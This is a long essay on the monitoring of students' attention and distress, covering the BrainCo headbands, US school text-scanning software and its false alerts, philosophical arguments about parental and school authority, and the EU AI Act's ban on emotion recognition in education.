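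Studies of parental control apps also leave cause and effect unclear. In 2018 Arup Kumar Ghosh and colleagues surveyed 215 American parents and their children aged 13 to 17. Parents who granted their children little autonomy were the most likely to use monitoring apps, and more parental control was associated with more online risks for the teenager. A single survey can't show whether the apps make matters worse by pushing teenagers into secrecy or whether parents install them after something has gone wrong.

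### The BrainCo headbands

The BrainCo headband case in China shows what can happen when teachers and parents receive data on a child's attention. Accounts of the case often conflate two stories from 2019, one about a large trial at unnamed schools and the other about the use of the headbands at a single primary school.

The press first reported the trial in January 2019. It lasted 21 days and involved 10,000 pupils aged 10 to 17, according to Tes' *Brain scan headsets used to check on pupils* (2019), which drew on a report in New Scientist. The Independent reported that teachers could follow the readings and coloured lights of the pupils' headbands live, and that pupils also spent 25 minutes a day at home on a smartphone game meant to improve their concentration.

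BrainCo's founder, Bicheng Han, said that pupils had improved their grades by 10% and needed less time for homework. The company had not published the results in an academic journal. Russell Barkley, a professor of psychiatry at Virginia Commonwealth University, attributed any improvement to a placebo effect: "It's from the parents' expectation, not the products."

Parents who believe a device is improving their son's thinking may sit with him while he does his homework, or praise him more, and this could raise his grades. Even without that effect, a real improvement could have come from the headband, the daily game or teachers being able to see when pupils' attention drifted. Neither Tes nor The Independent mentions a comparison group.

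The named school is Xiaoshun Central Primary School in Jinhua, Zhejiang province. Sixth Tone's *School Ordered To Ax Brainwave-Detecting Headgear for Students* reports that an alumnus who had invested in BrainCo donated the headbands. Pupils began wearing them in September, probably of 2018, since Wall Street Journal reporters visited the school the following May. None of the reports on the 10,000-pupil trial shows whether this school took part.

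Zhang Yiwei, a teacher at the school, told the Journal that pupils who wore the headbands were "louder than usual" when they answered questions. The school said the devices had made lessons more efficient and improved concentration. Some pupils credited the headbands with near-perfect marks, but others found them distracting and uncomfortable. One said that at first "it felt like they were controlling us". In the Journal's video report, a pupil said his parents punished him for low attention scores.

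His case shows that an attention score can be hard for parents to interpret. His parents had no way to know whether he had been daydreaming or concentrating with his eyes shut, since both can lower an EEG score.

After the Journal's report in autumn 2019, a hashtag about the headbands drew more than 220 million views on the Chinese social network Weibo, and education officials ordered the school to stop using them. The officials insisted that the parents had consented, but this did not settle the matter for the wider public.

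BrainCo replied that the public had misunderstood the Journal's report and that the headband was for improving concentration, according to Zhuang's *Chinese primary school stops using headbands to study pupils’ concentration levels* in the South China Morning Post. A spokesperson said that pupils trained with it once or twice a week for at most half an hour. The company's assurance that teachers saw only class averages may have been true at Xiaoshun. But earlier that year it had said of the trial that the headbands could help teachers identify pupils who needed extra help, which would require individual scores. If the boy's account of his parents punishing him for his scores is right, individual scores were also reaching at least one home.

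### Software that scans for distress

Schools in the United States have gone much further with text scanning. When the software finds signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, it sends the school an alert with the pupil's name and the text. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, found 14 companies that sell such services, mostly for middle and high schools, and studied their websites between February and June 2024.

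| What the company's website describes | Companies out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring around the clock, wherever the pupil is | 12 |
| AI that flags pupils' activity | 10 |
| Alerts to school staff after hours | 10 |
| A team of people who review the alerts | 6 |
| A platform where parents see their own child's information | 6 |
| Monitoring of at least some activity on pupils' own computers or phones | 5 |
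| A "wellness" or "risk" score for each pupil | 4 |
| Contacting the police after hours when the company sees a need | 2 |

These descriptions come from marketing material, so they may leave things out or exaggerate. One company, Sergeant Laboratories, had almost nothing on its website and declined to explain what it monitors. Only one of the 14 companies published prices.

Most of these companies can monitor pupils at night and at weekends, when no teacher is at work. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), a study by the American research institute RAND, examines what schools do with the alerts the companies send. The researchers interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others, and described their findings in an essay for Time. Many schools send weekend and holiday alerts about suicide risk to the local police, because nobody at the school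 is on duty to read them. The researchers also heard of schools using alerts for discipline. One teacher told them about a pupil with mental health problems who was suspended and should have seen a counsellor instead.

The interviews also produced evidence of benefit. School staff and health care providers described pupils at imminent risk of suicide whom no other programme at the school would have found, K-12 Dive reported. This is a serious argument for monitoring in districts with too few counsellors, because most screening for suicide risk relies on pupils reporting their own thoughts, and many don't disclose them.

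Opting out is also hard for families. RAND's researchers found that in many districts, parents must accept the scanning or buy the child a computer themselves. Children who can't afford their own device are therefore likely to do far more of their private writing under surveillance, as O'Daffer and colleagues also note.

### How many alerts are false

Companies do not publish their rates of false alerts, so the public figures come from school districts that kept count. Lurye (2025) obtained records from the district in Lawrence, Kansas, for the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. In ten months, the company Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms caused by homework.

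Errors in monitoring software have disrupted students' work. Gaggle's software flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and deleted them from the students' online storage, and the school called the students to the principal's office. Those who had kept copies could show that the software was wrong. One student said the system had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

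The same records could also be used to defend the software. Although nearly two-thirds of the alerts were nonissues, the school thought more than 400 were worth its time, and officials said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Detecting one such threat might justify false alerts that each take a counsellor five minutes.

Within a year, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, roughly a tenth of the total, according to The Seattle Times and The Associated Press. Their investigation, *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, republished by Value the Markets, found that the tools often helped counsellors reach pupils who might have struggled in silence. It also found that anyone with the links could open the flagged documents, which still had pupils' names attached. These included poems, college essays,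 and writing about heartbreak, addiction and eating disorders.

Alert counts from different districts are hard to compare. Polk County in Florida, with more than 100,000 pupils, reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, far fewer than Lawrence had in ten months. The Polk figure comes from the county's school safety programme and may cover only the alerts that reached its officers. Seventy-two of the cases, about one in seven, led to involuntary hospitalisation under a Florida law that allows mental health examinations without consent. No public record shows how many of those children were in danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic.

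One of the worst outcomes on record followed an alert that correctly detected violent language in a joke. A 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican, typed an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat on her school account, and Gaggle's software flagged it. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, and officers arrested her that morning. Her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest.

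The software had correctly found words about killing, but anyone who read the whole chat could have seen that it was a joke. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school had misused the product and that he wished it had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". His complaint about the school and the law is reasonable, but Gaggle is also one of the two companies whose websites describe contacting the police.

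A program with a high accuracy figure can still raise mostly false alarms. Bark, another supplier, puts the accuracy of its severe self-harm alerts above 95%. The figure appears in *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021), a study by staff of Bark and the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. As a hypothetical example, suppose that pupils write 10,000 messages, ten of which signal real danger, and that a program sorts 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the dangerous messages and flag about 500 harmless ones. Bark has people review its alerts, which should remove many of the mistakes, but a district that buys software without human review has to check the alerts itself.

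Sumner and colleagues compared 227 pupils who had triggered a severe alert with 1,135 who had not; their average age was 13. Pupils who had earlier set off five or more other kinds of alert, such as those for cyberbullying or depression, had about 79 times the odds of a severe one. However, both the earlier alerts and the severe ones came from Bark's software, and the study did not establish which pupils went on to attempt suicide.

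### Claims that the software saves lives

The companies' case for monitoring rests on the deaths and injuries they say it has prevented. GoGuardian (2025) estimates that its Beacon tool has kept 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020. Checking that number would require knowing what each student would have done if the school had never received the alert.

GoGuardian also cites more testable evidence, *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* (2025), which compares 65 American counties where schools used Beacon steadily with 1,236 other counties. Youth suicide rates were similar in the two groups before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the rate was 26.4% lower in the counties with Beacon, and the gap remained after adjustment for population and region.

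The similar starting point makes this better evidence than a simple comparison of districts. But counties did not adopt Beacon at random, and those that adopted it may have hired counsellors or started other prevention programmes at the same time. County figures also include young people whose schools never used the software. The study warns that it supports only limited conclusions about cause. That caution matters when a company cites the 26% in a press release as part of a "proven track record".

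Reports from single districts are harder still to interpret. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that an average of two students a year died by suicide in Neosho, Missouri, before the district adopted Beacon, and that GoGuardian credits the software with a fall to zero. GoGuardian puts the earlier rate at 30 times the national average. Districts tend to look for help after an exceptionally bad period, and rates usually fall after such periods anyway. The fall may be partly due to the software, or to other steps the town took after the deaths.

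When RAND's researchers wrote in February 2024, no study had followed up both the pupils whom the software flagged and a sample of those it did not. Nobody could therefore say how many flagged pupils had really been at risk, or how many at-risk pupils the software had missed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complains in its report *Digital Dystopia* that districts meanwhile base their decisions on information from the companies that sell the products.

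### Pupils who know that someone may be reading

Scanning only works if pupils write down what troubles them on an account the school can read. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, about six in ten high school students at schools with monitoring agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because of it. Eight in ten said they were more careful about what they searched for. That caution could prevent cruel messages, but it could also keep a 15-year-old from looking up the symptoms of depression.

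The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025) reported that pupils in Lawrence had turned Gaggle's name into a verb, asking one another, "Will this get Gaggled?" The joke shows that pupils have started to consider who might read what they write. If they move their private conversations to their own phones, the number of alerts will fall, and a district could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in their mental health.

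O'Daffer and colleagues cite research in which most parents, teachers and administrators supported scanning for signs of harm, while pupils' attitudes were mixed. *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk* (2020) describes a trial system that used social media data to estimate suicide risk and showed the results to school staff on a dashboard. High school students and staff both saw advantages over the school's existing programme, but the system's handling of private messages made them less enthusiastic.

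Student journalists and artists in Lawrence sued their school district in 2025, arguing that its surveillance was unconstitutional. The district asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. Smith reported in the Kansas Reflector article *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district did not tell the court it had moved to ManagedMethods, a company with a similar product.

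## The arguments for parental authority, school authority and student autonomy

The student journalists and artists who sued the Lawrence district argued that its surveillance was unconstitutional, and they could be right even if all of Gaggle's alerts had been correct. Data on false alerts and grades can show the effects of monitoring, but not who has the right to order it. Parents, schools and students each have a case, though most of the philosophers whose arguments support those cases were not writing about webcams.

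### Parents as trustees

The classic argument for parental authority comes from the philosopher John Locke, whose *Second Treatise of Government* appeared in 1689. Locke wanted to refute the idea that kings rule by the same natural right as fathers, so he had to explain where a father's power comes from. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A free person directs her own actions within the law, and she needs reason to do so.
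2. Young children do not yet have enough reason.
3. Parents have a duty to look after their children until they do.
4. Parents can't carry out that duty without some power over the child.
5. So parents have that power, but only for the child's sake and only until she can reason for herself.

Locke argued that parents' power over their children "arises from" the duty to care for them, and he concluded that a father who abandons that care loses his power. On this view, a parent who turns on the webcam has to explain how it helps the child grow up, and can't justify it just by saying that the child is hers.

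In *Special Agents*, the philosopher Robert Noggle explains why parents' authority over their children needs justification. Children are persons, and it would count as oppression if one adult gave another the orders that parents routinely give their children. Noggle compares parents to fiduciaries, people who manage something on another person's behalf. A fiduciary has a good deal of discretion but loses it if she fails in her duties.

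Locke's second premise is less convincing for attention than for crossing a busy road. In research that mostly involves adults, minds wander for roughly 30% of study time. A 14-year-old who drifts off during algebra is doing what adults do, so her lapses are poor evidence that she can't reason. Her parents have a better argument if she can't yet see how tonight's homework affects the courses open to her in two years.

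In *Family Values* (2014), Brighouse and Swift argue that children need a close relationship with a loving adult who has authority over them, and that many adults have a strong interest in giving that kind of care. Both require parents to have some freedom to run the household and share what they care about. Brighouse and Swift conclude that parents have only the rights that the relationship needs. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that this allows parents more than some liberals would accept, though much less than many parents now claim. In a reply to critics, *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity* (2015), Brighouse and Swift stress that children are vulnerable and never consented to the relationship.

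Bedtime stories easily pass this test, because reading together helps parent and child become close. Sitting with a child while she does her algebra passes for the same reason. A minute-by-minute attention score is harder to defend, since families have always managed to be close without one. A parent could answer that homework causes an argument every evening and that software would replace the nagging. That may be true in some homes, but a pupil in the BrainCo case said his parents punished him for low scores, so the software can also cause new conflicts.

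### Schools, delegated care and the duty to teach

One argument for school authority is that parents delegate part of their own. Locke allowed a father to entrust his son's education to a tutor, who then held part of the father's power. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that a schoolmaster stands in the parent's place, with as much of the parent's power as his job requires. On this argument, because a teacher's job includes keeping pupils on task, the school may check whether they are.

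The other argument is that a school has its own duty, independent of parents, to educate every pupil, including the quiet ones who never ask for help and those whose parents take no interest. One teacher can't follow 30 pupils at once, so if software can show who is stuck, a school that refuses to use it will leave some pupils behind. The trial of the Lumilo smart glasses gives this some support, because pupils with lower prior achievement gained most.

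These two arguments lead to different conclusions when parents object. If parents delegate their authority to the school, they can presumably withdraw this part of it. If the school's authority comes from its duty to the child, a parent's refusal isn't decisive, just as a parent can't forbid a teacher to mark the child's work. But a school that relies on its duty to teach has to show that monitoring helps it teach, and signed consent forms are not evidence of that.

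Schools often cite safety as well. *Surveillance in Schools* (2019), an American law review article, calls safety and better educational outcomes the "twin justifications" for watching students. They support different equipment, since a camera at the school gate won't improve learning and an attention score won't stop an intruder. A school that cites safety when it buys attention software makes the software seem more urgent than it is.

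The *Forum Guide to the Privacy of Student Information* (2006), from NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, listed classrooms and hallways among the places where cameras do not infringe students' privacy. This makes sense for behaviour, which everyone in the room can see anyway, but it doesn't extend to whether a pupil is thinking about the lesson, which nobody can see. Practice now varies, and *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* (Ray and Boitey, 2026) describes schools that put cameras in hallways but keep them out of classrooms.

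The State of Connecticut's *Video Surveillance Cameras in Schools* advises schools to announce their cameras, partly because a notice "will blunt any argument about an expectation of privacy". That may be sound legal advice, but it's circular as an ethical argument, because it would let a school take away any kind of privacy by announcing in the student handbook that it was doing so.

A school's interests can also differ from its students'. Rubel and Jones's *Student Privacy in Learning Analytics* examines universities that collect data on adult students to improve learning and run the institution better. A university that wants a higher graduation rate could improve its teaching, but steering students into courses they are likely to pass, or changing whom it admits, may be easier.

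Helping some students can harm others. Rubel and Jones imagine a statistics course in which the bottom 25% of students can't continue. The system identifies those likely to fail, and the instructor gives them extra help. If they succeed, other students must take their place in the bottom quarter. Rubel and Jones conclude only that a university can't justify the system just because somebody benefits, not that the outcome is unfair. They also ask what else the money could have paid for, such as more teaching staff. The same question applies to the 31 million yuan that Nanjing University reportedly spent.

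### Students, now and as future adults

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), an essay in the philosophy of education, sets out his distinction between two kinds of children's rights. Dependency rights, such as the right to food and shelter, apply immediately. Rights-in-trust are "autonomy rights in escrow", which adults must protect until the child is old enough to exercise them. An adult can violate such a right years before then. Feinberg's example is cutting off a child's legs, which violates her future right to walk where she likes.

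A girl whose laptop always brings her back to her work may reach 18 without having learned to do so herself, and on Feinberg's view her parents would have damaged the autonomy they were holding in trust for her. But Feinberg also thought a trustee must sometimes protect a child's future against the child herself, and her parents could argue that failing algebra would close off engineering. Finding out which danger is greater would take years, because researchers would have to follow monitored and unmonitored children into adulthood.

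Some philosophers also doubt that the right adds anything. No upbringing can keep every option open, because a child who spends her hours practicing to become a concert violinist can't spend them training as a gymnast. If the right only guarantees a reasonable range of options, it's hard to distinguish from the ordinary duty to raise a child well.

Kay Mathiesen's 2013 argument against parental monitoring relies less on the distant future. She argues that children have a right to privacy from their parents in what they read, write and receive online, because privacy respects the capacities for autonomy and relationships they already have and helps those capacities grow. She concludes that parents should not follow the common advice to check a child's browsing history and messages.

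The obligation can give way to a more serious one, so she leaves room for parents to act when there is real danger. She opposes a law against parental snooping because she thinks it would do more harm than good. She also extends the obligation to teachers and counsellors.

Some writers on the family, such as Ferdinand Schoeman, doubt that the language of rights suits a relationship as intimate as that between parent and child. Mathiesen answers that a reader who dislikes talk of children's rights can take her argument as a claim about what parents ought to do. Another possible objection is that children mind less than she supposes. *Children's critical evaluation of parental mediation*, Leslie Haddon's study of interviews from nine European countries, found that children were generally positive about their parents' involvement in their internet use. They objected when parents gave advice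 clumsily or without reasons, and as they got older they expected more independence, trust and space of their own. Mathiesen can accept most of this, because a child may welcome her parents' advice and still not want them to read her messages.

Her argument fits some kinds of attention monitoring better than others. She thinks searches and messages reveal what a child believes and intends. An attention score alone doesn't show what the child was thinking about, so on that ground it intrudes less than a browsing history. But systems like Alpha School's also record the screen, and her argument fully applies to those recordings.

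In their discussion of adult students, Rubel and Jones define privacy as a relation between a person, some information and somebody who might get it. A student's grades may be private from an employer but not from her academic adviser. So a university may have a good reason to study how students use online lectures without having a good reason to show each student's habits to her instructor.

Rubel and Jones also suggest that a university shouldn't collect information about behaviour it has no legitimate reason to influence, even if that information would help to predict success. Churchgoing or political activism might predict grades, but a university has no business advising a student to pray more or protest less. It probably does have a legitimate reason to influence attention in a lecture, since lecturers have always tried to hold it.

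Rubel and Jones's broader worry does apply to attention. Grades and graduation rates matter only as signs of other things, including critical thinking and the ability to act for one's own reasons. Otherwise, a university could achieve its aims by giving everyone a diploma. If constant observation makes students adopt the observer's priorities, a university might raise its measured results while undermining the purpose of education. They admit that this depends partly on how much monitoring changes people. The evidence on motivation comes largely from a small study of preschoolers and from exams, and it does not settle that question.

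In the meantime, they want students to know about the data collection and to have a real chance to opt out. They do not think a student has an autonomous choice if the only way to avoid the collection is to go to another university. By that standard, the interns on the ViBe platform had no autonomous choice.

### Can an accurate, harmless reading wrong someone?

A basic complaint about monitoring is that learning someone's state of mind without her agreement wrongs her, even if the reading is right and nothing bad comes of it. Most other complaints concern the consequences of monitoring, such as a false flag or a punishment. A rough parallel is secretly reading a friend's diary, which takes away her say over who knows her thoughts even if she never finds out.

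Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno developed this idea for brain data in 2017. People normally protect their thoughts by choosing what to say and show. A headset wearer can't filter what she gives away, because she doesn't fully control the signals it picks up and can't know what others might learn from them. Ienca and Andorno conclude that existing privacy rules are not enough, because those rules mostly deal with information people have already shared. They propose a right to mental privacy that would cover both the brain signals and any use of them.

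The legal scholar Nita Farahany treats mental privacy as part of a wider right to cognitive liberty, meaning self-determination over one's own brain and mental experience. This right protects both using and refusing brain technology. A student at the Nanjing vocational university exercises it when she puts on a headband to practise steadying a ball, while a school that makes a pupil wear one takes away some of her cognitive liberty. In *Minding rights*, Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues (2023), including Farahany, were still looking for a minimal shared definition of these rights, so their boundaries are not settled.

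Ienca and Andorno argue that mental privacy, like most privacy rights, can be limited when the restriction is necessary and proportionate. They describe a car system that would monitor a driver's brainwaves and vibrate the steering wheel when concentration dropped. Daydreaming in class doesn't endanger lives as drowsy driving does, so a school would need a much better reason for such monitoring than the risk that a pupil will miss something.

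An obvious objection is that teachers have always read faces, so if it's wrong to infer a state of mind from outward signs, every good teacher routinely does wrong. Ienca and Andorno argue that brain data is different because advanced brain technology gives much deeper access to the mind than older methods such as lie detectors, which rely on outward signs like the pulse and are not very accurate. But this answer doesn't help much against the products schools use. A webcam relies on outward signs just as a teacher does, and the EEG detector that did well on people whose data it was trained on was only a little better than guessing on new people.

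Critics need to be careful when combining two common complaints, that the software doesn't work and that it reads minds. A detector that is barely better than chance reveals very little of what a student is thinking, and its main fault is that it misjudges her. As detectors improve, they will misjudge fewer students but reveal more of what students are thinking. Better accuracy answers only the complaint about errors, though vendors often write as if it answered both.

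### A teacher's glance and a continuous score

Defenders of attention-monitoring software can argue that good teachers are allowed to notice when a student stops paying attention, and that the software only does this more reliably. In 2007 Bryan Warnick examined a similar comparison for school cameras, asking how video resembles and differs from the in-person supervision that schools already accept. The most important differences between attention software and a teacher's supervision are how long students are watched, what record is kept, who sees the results and whether students can respond.

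| | Teacher's glance | Continuous inference | Could a design remove the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few seconds, shared among the class | Every minute, sometimes at home too | Mostly, by checking rarely and only in lessons |
| Record | A memory that usually fades | Scores that staff can search later | Yes, by deleting them or never storing them |
| Audience | The teacher and perhaps some classmates | Possibly parents, managers and the vendor | Mostly, by showing the result to one person |
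| Answering back | The pupil can explain at once | Often nobody is there to hear her | Only by involving a person |

Software can monitor each pupil for much longer than a teacher can. In a 45-minute lesson with 30 pupils, a teacher who did nothing but look at each pupil in turn would spend 90 seconds on each. Software that checks every pupil once a minute, in five such lessons a day over a 190-day school year, makes 42,750 checks on each pupil. The invented detector, which wrongly flagged an average of 7.2 of every 45 checks, would wrongly flag each pupil 6,840 times a year. A designer could reduce the checks to a handful per lesson, though a vendor who sells complete data has little reason to.

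The record is the easiest difference to remove. Delft's IntelliEye program, for example, never sent webcam video off the learner's computer. But a record can also help a student. Some teachers decide early in the school year that a child is lazy and never reconsider, and a log of steady work could help the child prove them wrong.

Rubel and Jones show why it matters who can see a student's data, even when everyone means well. An instructor who sees that a student watched all the online lectures the night before the test may mark her essay more harshly without noticing, although the mark should depend only on the work. In a demanding technical course, weaker students may need to replay lectures many times, and they may do so less if they know the instructor can see. An instructor might therefore choose not to have the data.

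Giving only the student access to her record protects her less than it seems to. Rubel and Jones point out that an employer can ask her for any record she can get, and if she needs the job, she will probably hand it over. Deleting the data protects her better than any rule about access.

When a teacher suspects that a pupil isn't paying attention, the pupil can explain that she was working out the last step, and the teacher can ask what she got. Monitoring software gives her no way to reply unless a designer adds one, such as a button to contest a flag, and the button is useless unless somebody acts on it. Privacy International warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's conclusion without checking it, which could make a teacher less inclined to believe the pupil. It also describes a "one-way mirror", in which companies watch learners constantly but refuse to explain their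 algorithms, so schools can't check the results either. Outsiders such as local authorities may then make decisions about a child from the data alone, without drawing on what her teacher knows about her.

The need for someone to listen is the one difference that software design can't remove, and listening takes up the teacher time that the software is supposed to save. A tool that checked rarely, kept no records, informed only the teacher and left the teacher to talk with the student would be close to what a good teacher does. The comparison with a teacher can therefore justify a tool of that kind, but not a product that stores scores for years or sends them to parents in the evening.

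### When overriding the student is defensible

A parent can accept all these differences and still say that her child needs the monitoring. This is a paternalistic argument, and it can succeed. Adults who base their authority on trusteeship have also accepted its limits, and four conditions follow from them:

- The monitoring has to bring a real benefit to this child, because a trustee acts for the person in her care.
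- No milder means would do the job. Brighouse and Swift's principle that parents have only the rights they need points the same way.
- It has to end on a fixed date, since the authority behind it is temporary and the child must eventually manage without it.
- Somebody has to review it and hear the child's side, ideally a person who didn't order it.

Suppose a pupil has missed several assignments in a row, and her parents ask for the webcam to run during homework for six weeks, with a review at the end. The time limit and review meet two conditions that most products don't meet by default. The other two, evidence of benefit and the lack of a less intrusive alternative, are harder to meet. BrainCo claimed better grades without a comparison group, and a weekly text message to parents listing missing work is cheaper, less intrusive and supported by far better evidence.

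The case for interference is stronger when a pupil shows signs of suicidal intent, because it could save the pupil's life, and most people would accept brief interference even with an adult in that state. This justifies reading a particular message and calling the pupil's parents. It is a weaker argument for scanning everything that thousands of other pupils write, because each of them benefits much less and a school might reach some of those at risk through counsellors.

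The strength of the parents' request depends partly on the pupil's age. At nine, she probably can't weigh a missed worksheet against next year's maths, so Locke's premise about reason fits her well. Her parents already make most of her decisions, and she has years left to practise without a camera. But her parents can usually sit at the table with her, so the request may still fail because a milder option exists. The preschoolers who lost interest in an activity after a camera monitored them were also even younger than she is.

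A 16-year-old student can understand the trade-off and argue about it. She will be managing her own studies in about two years, so each month of monitoring leaves her less time to learn how. She can also agree to milder measures that a small child couldn't manage, such as setting her own limit on distracting websites.

A camera or screen log will probably also reveal more about a 16-year-old than about a younger child. *Parental Controls and Device Monitoring Are Tools of Oppression* (Miller, 2026), published by an American youth rights group, presents a teenager's account of parents who used device monitoring to control them, expose their gender identity and restrict their contact with friends. This is one story from a campaign group, and most parents don't behave like this. But it shows how parents can install a tool for a child's good and end up using it for purposes that they, as trustees,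 have no right to pursue.

Ferracioli (2015), in *Why the Family?*, objects that the interests Brighouse and Swift rely on don't account for the different stages of the parent-child relationship. If she is right, their defence of parental authority may fit a small child better than a teenager, which would make it a weak basis for monitoring a 16-year-old. According to *What Justifies the Family* in The Philosophers' Magazine, Brighouse and Swift also limit that authority themselves, because they hold that parents must raise a child with enough autonomy to become the author of her own life.

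Parents of a 16-year-old can fairly reply that she has more to lose, with important exams coming, and that the West Virginia text messages helped high school pupils but had no significant effect on younger ones. So the benefit may grow with age even as parents' authority shrinks. But a benefit doesn't by itself give parents authority. Plenty of adults would also work better if somebody checked on them every evening, and few people think this gives their parents the right to do it.

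The parental argument does not apply to a 20-year-old at university, because parental authority, on Locke's account, is a trust that ends when the child can reason for herself. Her parents may stop paying her fees, and she may agree to share her grades in return for the money, but that is a bargain between adults. A university can still have its own reasons to watch her, such as keeping an exam fair to other candidates. *Associate Professor Alan Rubel on Data Mining in Higher Ed* (UW–Madison iSchool, 2020) reports that Rubel, Kyle Jones and Ellen LeClere have proposed treating universities as "information fiduciaries" towards their students. The university would then owe its students a trustee's loyalty in handling their data, without having a parent's power to decide what is good for them.

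## Who must consent under the law

Treating universities as information fiduciaries is still only a proposal. The laws that already apply to attention monitoring vary widely, and many predate the products. Useful points of comparison are who decides whether the monitoring goes ahead, at what age that changes, whether refusing disadvantages the student, and whether the law covers attention data at all.

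Whether the law requires consent often depends on whether it covers the data. Many school privacy rules came out of debates over fingerprint readers and face recognition, so they protect data that can identify a pupil. Attention software doesn't need to identify pupils, because the school already knows who they are. It estimates their mental state, and rules about identification may not cover those estimates.

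### The European Union's ban

In the EU, consent from a parent or a student of any age does not allow a school to use one large class of attention monitoring. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. It makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons but not for consent. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

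Attention is less obviously an emotion. The Act's examples include happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction, but not attention. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) nevertheless list a school's use of emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention as an example of a banned practice. *Prohibited practices*, a page on the website of the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also lists AI that monitors the attention of students or teachers.

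The Commission reads "emotions" broadly, so that companies can't escape the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. Its guidelines don't bind the courts, and a vendor could reasonably argue that, on the ordinary meaning of the words, attention is a cognitive state and not an emotion. But the reasons for the ban apply equally to attention. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, identifies the main reason as the imbalance of power between institutions and the people in them. The Act's preamble also cites the weak science behind emotion recognition, and the same criticism applies to attention detectors that barely beat chance on new people.

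The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which under the AI Act means data on measurable features of a person's body or behaviour, whether or not those features can identify the person. The table shows how the Commission's interpretation applies to several kinds of monitoring.

| Monitoring | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| A school infers attention from faces, eye movements or EEG | Banned |
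| A school infers emotions from the way pupils type | Banned |
| A university tracks gaze in an online exam to spot forbidden notes | Not banned, unless the software also infers anxiety or another emotion |
| A school scans what pupils write for signs of distress | Not banned, because the text is not biometric data |
| Software detects fatigue | Not banned, because fatigue is a physical state |
| A learner uses an emotion-recognition app outside any institution | Not banned, unless a school requires the app |

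The ban's treatment of text is odd from a pupil's point of view. It stops a school from inferring from her face that she is bored, but not from searching her messages for suicidal thoughts, which most people would consider far more private.

The Commission also distinguishes detecting an obvious movement, such as a newsreader's smile, from inferring an emotion from it, such as happiness. Only the inference counts as emotion recognition, so a European university could probably calculate a heads-up rate like Nanjing University's if nobody used it to infer attention. The ban would be hard to enforce against a university that called the figure a headcount, because the camera and the number would be the same either way.

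The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The Commission doesn't accept students' well-being or motivation as a medical reason, and it regards a system for detecting depression in schools as banned. An employer may monitor concentration where a lapse would be dangerous, such as around heavy machinery. A vocational school could plausibly use the same argument for its workshop, but it would be much harder to make for a history lesson.

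The last row of the table matters most for the dispute between parents and children. The ban does not apply to a parent who buys a headband for use at home, but it does apply to a school that requires the same headband for homework. The AI Act therefore restricts schools much more than parents, and it gives little help to a child who objects to a device their parents want.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers exam proctoring. *Teaching without emotions*, a legal commentary, argues that the ban extends to intentions, and so to software that labels a candidate as probably planning to look off-screen. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, not intentions as the commentary claims. But the Commission interprets the ban using the Act's separate definition of emotion recognition systems, which includes intentions, so the argument has some merit. Software that reports "looked away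 for four seconds" seems to fall outside the ban, but it is less clear whether software that reports "probably intends to cheat" does.

### What "high-risk" means, and when it starts

The AI Act bans emotion recognition in education, with exceptions such as systems used for medical reasons. Some academic papers describe emotion recognition in schools as "high-risk" under the Act, but in education that category covers only systems exempt from the ban. The label is correct for emotion recognition in most other settings.

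High-risk systems are legal, but their makers and users have extra duties to manage risks, keep a human in charge and, in many cases, tell people that the system is in use. None of these duties gives a student or parent the power to refuse.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify software that monitors students for cheating during tests as high-risk. Platforms that track students' engagement and pass insights to teachers are not high-risk if they support learning and don't feed into a final grade. Software that infers engagement from faces is banned either way. But a platform that infers it from clicks and answer times could send a teacher a score on every pupil every day for years without being banned or high-risk.

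ViBe, the Indian platform that rewinds videos when its webcam check fails, shows another gap in the law. It checks whether the right student is present and alone, not what the student is feeling, and it does so during lessons rather than tests. A similar system in Europe might therefore avoid both the ban on emotion recognition and the high-risk rules for education, although data protection law would still apply to its face matching.

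The EU's high-risk rules for education don't apply yet, so a student who sits a proctored exam there this winter can't rely on them. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

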